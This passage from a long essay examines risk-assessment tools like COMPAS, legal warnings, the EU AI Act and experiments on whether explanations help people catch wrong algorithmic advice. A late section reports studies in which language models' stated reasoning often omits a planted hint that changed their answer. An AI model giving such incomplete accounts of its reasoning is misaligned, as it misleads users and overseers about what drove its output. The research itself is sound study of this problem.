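Only the warning about secrecy concerns the inputs, and a judge learns from it only that the weights are unknown. A judge who has read all five warnings still doesn't know which facts enter the formula, which questionnaire answers have no effect on the score, or which important facts COMPAS ignores. The warnings give the judge good reason to be uneasy about the score, but without knowing the inputs, the judge has no way to make sure a conviction isn't counted twice.

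The court quoted a warning from the Department of Corrections, much like the one in Northpointe's guide, that a young, unemployed person can score high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court left this out of the warnings it required, although it was more useful than those. A judge who had read it would be less likely to take "high risk of violence" as a description of a violent person, which is the mistake Stevenson and Slobogin worry about. The opinion also described the scores as based largely on criminal history, which is misleading about the violence score because age has such a large effect on it.

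The justices themselves had trouble finding out how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and that "few answers were available". The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool, which Abrahamson called a mistake. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record each time they considered it. That would have been more work than reading a standard notice, but it might have revealed a judge's misunderstanding of the score, which a higher court could then have corrected.

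### Testing the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants saw a computer's prediction, with or without the warnings.

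The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not who got bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

The researchers varied the experiment to test several possible explanations. People might not have understood the legal language, so one version put the warnings in plain English. The warnings might have been too vague, so another added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. Participants had also been deciding each case before they saw the prediction, and might have been reluctant to change their first answer, so a further version showed them the prediction from the start.

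| Version | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | None found |
| Warnings in plain language | None found |
| Plain language plus the machine's low accuracy | None found |
| The court's warnings, with no decision before seeing the prediction | None found |
| More cases involving violent crime | None found |
| Feedback and payment for correct answers | Small and only weakly significant |
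| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was good |

Estimates changed more easily than yes-or-no decisions, as in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. For example, someone who refuses bail above a 50 percent risk will still refuse it if their estimate falls from 62 to 56 percent after a warning.

Another possibility is that the warnings had little effect because the machine had little influence to begin with. In the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, which used a similar task, the computer's advice barely changed people's answers. If that was also true here, this experiment shows that warnings don't matter much to people who mostly discount the advice, and is less informative about a judge who relies on it. The participants also weren't judges, and they were deciding on bail, whereas the court wrote its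 warnings for sentencing.

The result for the graphical warnings is more worrying because those warnings did change decisions, but in the wrong cases. Even a warning that reduced trust in every prediction equally would do harm if the tool was right more often than wrong. Suppose a tool is right for 65 defendants out of 100, and a judge agrees with it 60 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The judge will be right for 39 of the 65 and 14 of the other 35, or 53 in total. If a warning reduces agreement to 50 percent for both groups, the judge will be right for only 50.

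To improve decisions, a warning has to make people doubt wrong scores more than right ones. The Wisconsin warnings give judges little help with this. The one about minority offenders comes closest because it points to a group of cases, but a judge can't tell from it whether to discount a Black defendant's score, or by how much. In Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment, a disclaimer modelled on that warning did not significantly change accuracy.

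### Errors and responsibility in hiring

A warning might still be useful if it made people check the evidence. *Check the box!* (2023) reports an experiment at the University of Graz that measured this directly. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, played personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

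The dashboard made three mistakes for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated another because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes by opening the pages about an applicant's background. They could also read the applicant's conversation with a chatbot about personality.

All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants needed to check the ratings against all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

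The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, people who had read it opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group given only the basic description. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on the chatbot conversations, compared with 15. But the researchers compared 18 measures of checking across the two jobs and only four differed significantly, so the evidence is weaker than these two results alone would make it seem.

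Telling people that they were responsible had no significant effect on checking, although they reported feeling more responsible. This was surprising because in earlier flight simulator research, people made responsible for their overall performance had checked more and made better decisions. One explanation in *Check the box!* is that people improve when they have to answer for how they reach a decision, but not when they have to answer for the result. Another is that experiment participants expect someone to judge them anyway.

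Neither message significantly increased the number of suitable applicants people chose. For the second job, the group warned about errors averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five, and the group with only the basic description averaged 4.46. Every group averaged more than four, so the task was too easy to show much improvement. People also spent their extra checking time for the second job on the chatbot conversations, where they couldn't find the dashboard's mistakes.

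The group warned about errors still rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 compared with 3.72 on a five-point scale). If judges reacted the same way, a warning might leave them more confident in decisions that were no better. Telling people where to look, as well as to look harder, would help. A judge who knows that COMPAS counts arrests can check the arrest record, while one who knows only that COMPAS makes mistakes might reread the victim's statement instead.

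### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than Wisconsin's warnings by placing duties on both the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the risk that a person will reoffend, and the Dutch inspectorate found that OxRec qualifies as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is, its known limitations, and how to interpret its output. The supplier must also describe the input data where appropriate, but the article doesn't plainly require a list of weights or an account of what drives the scores.

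Users may not learn much from an accuracy figure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 percent of a group reoffend, a tool that never predicts a new offence will be right more than 95 percent of the time. A judge reading "30 percent" would learn more from the tool's calibration, meaning whether about 30 percent of people with that result reoffend. But very few studies of risk tools report calibration.

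These instructions also go to the organisation, which has to pass them on. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A judge who reads the score in a probation report may not be one of those people. Training can also be misleading, as the Dutch podcast on OxRec was.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

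Awareness of automation bias probably isn't enough, since explaining it to the students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The duty to let people notice malfunctions is more demanding and potentially more useful. Even if Dutch probation officers had been fully aware of their bias, they could not have recognised OxRec's swapped formulas from what was on their screens.

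As adopted, the Act applied these duties to systems like OxRec from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 date to December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on these duties should check the dates in the current version of the Act.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. An obvious way around this rule is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

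In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

This makes the law depend on how much people rely on a score, not just on whether a person signs the form. But reliance is hard to establish, because a high agreement rate like the Dutch probation officers' doesn't prove it. A court would need evidence of what happens when an otherwise good application has a low score.

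In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a person may learn about their score. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how their personal data had produced the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't follow it, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

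Under the invented tool described earlier, for example, the 19-year-old could learn that he would have scored 0 instead of 4 at age 25. He could then tell the judge that his "high risk" label came entirely from his age.

The two courts also treated trade secrets differently. In Wisconsin, the company could keep its weights secret as long as judges received a notice saying so. The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

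Neither ruling settles what a defendant can demand. The GDPR doesn't cover police and other authorities when they work on criminal cases. A separate directive covers that work and sets similar limits on automated decisions. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision. Explanations under the GDPR and the AI Act go to the person affected, so they will help a judge who misunderstands the score only if that person or a lawyer raises the point.

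### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Green thinks most rules of this kind require something people can't do. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise the user's freedom to disagree with it, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He wrote before the final AI Act and both credit rulings, but his main objections still apply to them.

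Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid because almost any human involvement may be enough. The 2023 ruling partly addresses this problem. Letting people override an algorithm does little good if they do so in the wrong cases, and Green cites research in which both laypeople and officials tended to override algorithms in harmful ways. None of the policies define "meaningful" oversight. They suggest that the person must be able to reject the output, understand the system, and consider all the relevant information, but Green doubts that people can do this reliably even after training.

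A more basic objection is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its bad predictions. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, so the staff's job has become more difficult.

He also thinks that the *Loomis* court contradicted itself. It praised risk tools for improving decisions, but approved this use of COMPAS because the sentence would have been the same without it. If a score can't change any decision, there is no reason to show it to a judge. The court could reply that several sentences may be reasonable for the same crime, and that a score can help a judge choose the conditions of supervision without deciding whether the person goes to prison. That would give COMPAS a real but limited role, which would still depend on judges knowing how much the score had influenced them.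 The sentencing judge's assurance in *Loomis* is weak evidence that they know this.

Green's more basic objection is weaker when the reviewer has information that the algorithm lacks. The Allegheny County call screeners could notice that a family with a long history had a very low score without being better than the tool at predicting child abuse, and Green acknowledges that they corrected many of the tool's errors. A judge can likewise notice a wrong date of birth, or a threat to a witness that the formula ignores, without being good at predicting crime.

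This suggests giving people a narrower job than the rules usually describe. A judge or probation officer could check that the inputs are right and consider important facts that the formula leaves out. The organisation would be responsible for testing the software and comparing its predictions with what happened, which individual users can't do. Green could accept most of this, and he agrees that better methods, such as training and having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, may improve human review.

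Agencies could also test their reviewers. *Check the box!* cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards. It suggests planting errors and pointing out any that users miss. A probation service could do this with invented defendants, giving one a wrong age or leaving out a conviction, and record how many officers noticed.

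## Whether showing users the inputs and weights helps

Explanations often make people follow a model more, but they rarely make people better at spotting its mistakes. Researchers have tested this many times, though mostly with house prices, medical cases and puzzles instead of defendants. Showing judges the inputs and weights behind a risk score may therefore not stop them from misusing it, even if they misuse it because they don't know what produced it.

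### Three ways to explain a score

The invented tool gives 4 points for youth, 3 for a record and 1 for unemployment. It rated the 19-year-old "high risk" with a score of 4.

A points table lists every input, its weight and the person's result. A judge reading the 19-year-old's table (4, 0, 0) would learn that his age produced the whole score and that the current charge played no part. The table is the calculation itself, so anyone can check it. But it only works for short formulas like the PSA's, whose nine factors fit on a page. Douglas County's child welfare tool has 460 possible inputs, which are too many to fit.

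A list of the largest contributions compares the person with a reference group, usually the average person. For a tool that adds up points, the sum is simple:

contribution of an input = person's points for it − average points for it

Suppose a quarter of defendants are under 25, so the average for age is 1 point and the 19-year-old's age contributes +3. If 40 percent have two or more convictions and half are unemployed, his clean record contributes −1.2 and his job −0.5. In a youth court where everyone is under 25, his age would contribute nothing. The judge there would see the label "high" above a list of contributions that were all zero or negative, even though the formula and the defendant were the same.

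A "what if" explanation, which researchers call a counterfactual, describes a change that would have altered the result, such as the 19-year-old being 25. The judge would learn that age decided the 19-year-old's label, but not that convictions and unemployment also count. This kind of explanation can also mislead the judge about the weights. The unemployed 45-year-old with two convictions would drop below "high" with either a job or one fewer conviction, so a judge might think the two facts matter equally, although one is worth 1 point and the other 3.

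### Apartment prices with visible weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (released in 2018 and published in 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Only some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from the presentation.

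In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model without weights followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, all the groups would have done better by copying the model.

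The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had the same result.

In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. The message led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't was no longer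 significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment. Anchoring might also have contributed in the first two experiments, because people who understood the model had just written down a high guess of its prediction. But people didn't make that guess in the fourth experiment and the gap remained, so anchoring on it can't be the whole explanation.

The three-bathroom apartment is like a defendant who has threatened a witness, because everyone could see the strange layout but the formula had no way to allow for it. A points table draws attention to facts that earn points, and so perhaps away from the threat. These experiments didn't test wrong inputs, such as a mistyped date of birth. A table might well help there, because a judge who reads "under 25: 4 points" while looking at a 45-year-old has an obvious reason to doubt the score.

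Showing users the weights may also make their own judgement less independent. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-fact model's weights gave first estimates that were closer to its predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions, apparently because they had learned the weights. A judge who knows well how a tool assigns points might also apply them when making a first estimate, and then take a matching score as confirmation.

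The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the formula's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. This suggests that publishing a formula can help someone who has time to look for its flaws, even if it doesn't help a judge during a hearing.

### Why judges set "what if" explanations aside

Yacoby and colleagues studied eight judges who had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench. The explanations shown to them had two boxes, one listing single changes that would have made the PSA-based recommendation stricter and the other listing changes that would have made it more lenient. The judges mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones and then ignored them. Several thought they had to work out which box described the defendant. Others saw a hypothetical pending charge and wanted to know what the charge was.

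After four judges misread the explanations, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain the idea correctly, but they still misread the explanations when they reached the cases. In a real court, a judge who made this mistake might detain someone because of a conviction that existed only in the explanation.

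Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, not what would have happened if the defendant's record had been different. The study didn't test this explanation. The judges may also have been reluctant to reconsider because they had already made a decision before they saw the "what if" statements.

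One judge did see a use for explanations. If a small change greatly altered the recommendation, this judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive. The judge might also use an explanation to decide what to ask about at a hearing, such as an old missed court date from before the defendant went through treatment.

Another judge objected that the PSA gave a defendant aged 20 or younger, with no record, a score of 2 for new arrests when he had "only got the one charge". Yacoby and colleagues think the score was probably due to his age. The judge used the PSA regularly and had the defendant's age on the screen, but didn't connect it with the score. It's only one remark, but it supports Stevenson and Slobogin's suspicion that judges may not realise youth has raised a score. They fear that judges will then think worse of the defendant, though this one thought worse of the tool. A points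 table would have shown the judge why the score was 2, since the PSA adds 2 points for being that young.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Several recent trials compare the same advice with and without an explanation. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students chose medications for written cases, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73 percent of the time. Adding the model's reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

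On average, the explanations helped. In 100 cases they would add about 4.6 correct answers and lose 1.3. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would increase the number of correct answers overall as long as the advice was right more than about 44 percent of the time. But the patients who benefit are not the ones who are harmed, and a patient who gets a wrong recommendation is worse off when it comes with a convincing reason.

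The students also became more confident when the advice was wrong. Expressing the advice as probabilities, such as 70 percent for one drug and 30 for another, didn't protect them. With that format, explanations of wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 when the model only named a drug. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons whether it is right or wrong, while people treat a good reason as a sign of a good answer.

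Other trials also found that explanations made people agree more without making them more discerning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is not a significant difference. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when people new to AI disagreed with a system that gave written explanations, they switched to its answer 76.7 percent of the time when it was right and 73.3 percent of the time when it was wrong.

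Clinical training seems to offer some protection against being swayed by persuasive AI explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool more whether or not it was right, but had a much weaker effect on people with clinical training. Clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which dates the study to August 2026.

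Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a study of radiologists. Doctors who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed written cases 7.2 percent more accurately than doctors who saw only its answer, and 9.7 percent more accurately than doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Perhaps the radiologists could check the steps against their own knowledge of the case. A judge can check a defendant's record in the same way, but has no comparable knowledge of how much each conviction should raise the risk.

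Most of these explanations were written reasons. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues instead tested a list showing how much each fact about a used car had contributed to an AI system's answer. They asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000 and gave them advice from the system, which the researchers had manipulated to be right only half the time. Some participants also saw the list.

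People who found the system more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up correct answers for its wrong ones. Once the researchers accounted for trust and responsibility, people who found the system more transparent tended to make fewer of these mistakes. The experiment is weaker evidence about the lists themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the lists, but not how transparent people found the system, and the correlation between seeing a list and giving up correct answers was 0.105, too small to be significant with 200 people.

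An explanation can also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to assess. They liked the explanations but accepted no more or less of the advice than people without them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, found that people who trusted an AI system more used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A judge might similarly read the reasons for a risk score instead of the defendant's file.

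### Explanations that make people reject advice

Some explanations give people a reason to reject advice. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans and saw an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the system had marked down borrowers for being non-white or female, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit.

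This advice was good only in the sense that it was profitable. Someone who refuses to penalise a borrower for her sex may understand the prediction and still object to using it. Similarly, a judge who learns that youth produced a "high" risk label might give a shorter sentence because young people are less to blame. That would be a reasonable use of the explanation, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the defendant was therefore unlikely to reoffend.

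People don't always want to know the reasons for a prediction. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They were less likely to avoid explanations that seemed purely financial or left out race and sex. Judges have no such bonus, but those who fear blame for releasing someone might also prefer not to learn that a score they find convenient is based on a fact they are uncomfortable using. If so, a court that wants judges to see the reasons should print them in the report rather than provide them only on request.

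People also don't necessarily override the right cases. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read biographies and decided whether to accept an AI system's guess that the subject was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when its explanation highlighted words related to gender, but their decisions became neither more accurate nor fairer.

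### Evidence without a recommendation

Another option is to help people examine the evidence without giving them an answer. Benk and Miller (2026) tested this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* with 290 people, who decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time, with or without an explanation. Another group could explore the evidence for and against the theme but received no recommendation.

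Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the researchers looked at how much evidence people needed before saying yes. Their measure was:

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often someone says yes when the theme is there, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't. Z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0. Suppose one person has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, and another has 80 and 40 percent. If the theme is there half the time, both are right in 70 percent of cases. But the first person's threshold is 0.29 and the second's is −0.29. If "yes" meant detaining a defendant, the second person would needlessly detain twice as many people.

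People who received a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people working alone, and those who also received an explanation had one 0.34 lower. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation differed from people working alone by only 0.09, which was not significant. They were also the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

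A lower threshold for saying yes isn't always worse, since the unaided participants were very reluctant to say yes and missed themes as a result. But the experiment shows that advice can change which mistakes people make without changing how many, and this wouldn't be visible in an accuracy figure. For bail, a tool without a recommendation might look like a PSA report that lists the nine factors without scores. The judge would then lose the tool's main benefit, which is that it combines those factors more consistently than a person can.

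### Reasons given by language models

COMPAS, the PSA and OxRec are fixed formulas, so someone with the weights can work out why a person got a particular score. A language model can explain its answer in ordinary words, but that explanation is also generated by the model and may leave out something that changed the answer.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint's influence. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used this test to compare ordinary language models with three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

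| Hint that changed the answer | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini | Qwen | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside one answer | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer presented as the model's own | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

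The reasoning models were clearly better at admitting a hint's influence, but for most hints they still omitted it more often than not. Chua and Evans suggest that training may be partly responsible. When they asked GPT-4o to grade responses, it gave higher grades to those that didn't admit the hint's influence. Training a model on similar grades could teach it to give tidier but less accurate reasons.

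In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and found higher rates, from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with 69.7 percent overall and 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain much of the difference. The rate also depends on the method of checking, and a second method gave 82.6 percent overall.

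These rates come from the models' working, which users may never read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the working but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. In 55.4 percent of cases where a model followed a misleading hint, the keywords appeared in the working but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither.

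A keyword is a rough sign, because an explanation can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion changed the model's answer. The models also date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better or worse. Because the planted hint is artificial, the test shows that stated reasons can omit a decisive influence, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

### How an incomplete reason misleads

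Suppose a court asked a language model to rate the 19-year-old, and his age pushed the rating to "high". But the model's stated reasons are his serious charge and lack of a fixed address. Both facts are true, so a judge who checks them will find nothing wrong and may trust the rating more.

The judge now has a false belief about the inputs. If the judge thinks the rating ignored age, they might add something for youth and so count it twice. If they think the seriousness of the charge raised the rating, they might discount a rating that the charge hadn't affected. If someone had mistyped the date of birth, the judge would have no reason to check it. A judge given no explanation would at least know that the reasons were missing.

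This mistake is easy to make because a reason can be true of the defendant without being why the model gave its answer. A reader can check whether the reason is true by opening the file, but finding out whether it affected the answer requires an experiment, such as running the case again with only the age changed. Some Allegheny call screeners did something similar by running their tool with and without a family member. One repeat isn't enough with a language model, because its answers can change for unrelated reasons, as Chua and Evans found in about 1 to 5 percent of cases.

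Explanations of simple formulas can also be false. If the Dutch probation organisations had printed OxRec's published weights beside each result, officers would have seen weights that the software wasn't using. To be accurate, the explanation would have had to come from the same calculation as the score. Even then, an officer could have noticed the swapped formulas only by comparing them with the published ones.

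### What each view can claim

In some trials, explanations made people follow advice more without making them better at rejecting wrong advice, which supports the view that users defer too much. The nurse-scheduling study suggests that this happens because people read the explanation instead of the evidence. But explanations don't always increase deference, since showing people the apartment model's weights didn't make them follow it more closely on ordinary apartments.

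The apartment experiments count against the view that misunderstanding is the main problem, because the people who understood the model best made no better use of it. However, these participants had little need to know the inputs, since on most apartments they would have done best to copy the model. Knowing the inputs should matter most when users have information the model lacks, and it did help in the demand-forecasting experiment described earlier. Most of the trials also measured whether people got the right answer, not what they believed about the inputs or whether they counted a fact twice.

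The best support for the view that users mostly discount scores comes from the judges, who set the "what if" explanations aside and said they cared more about the facts of the case. Chan's study of loan officers shows that an explanation can also give people a new reason to reject a prediction. Neither study shows that explanations are useless to someone who wants to understand a score. The judge who objected to the young defendant's score of 2 was asking what had produced it, and nobody has tested whether a points table would have changed that judge's decision.
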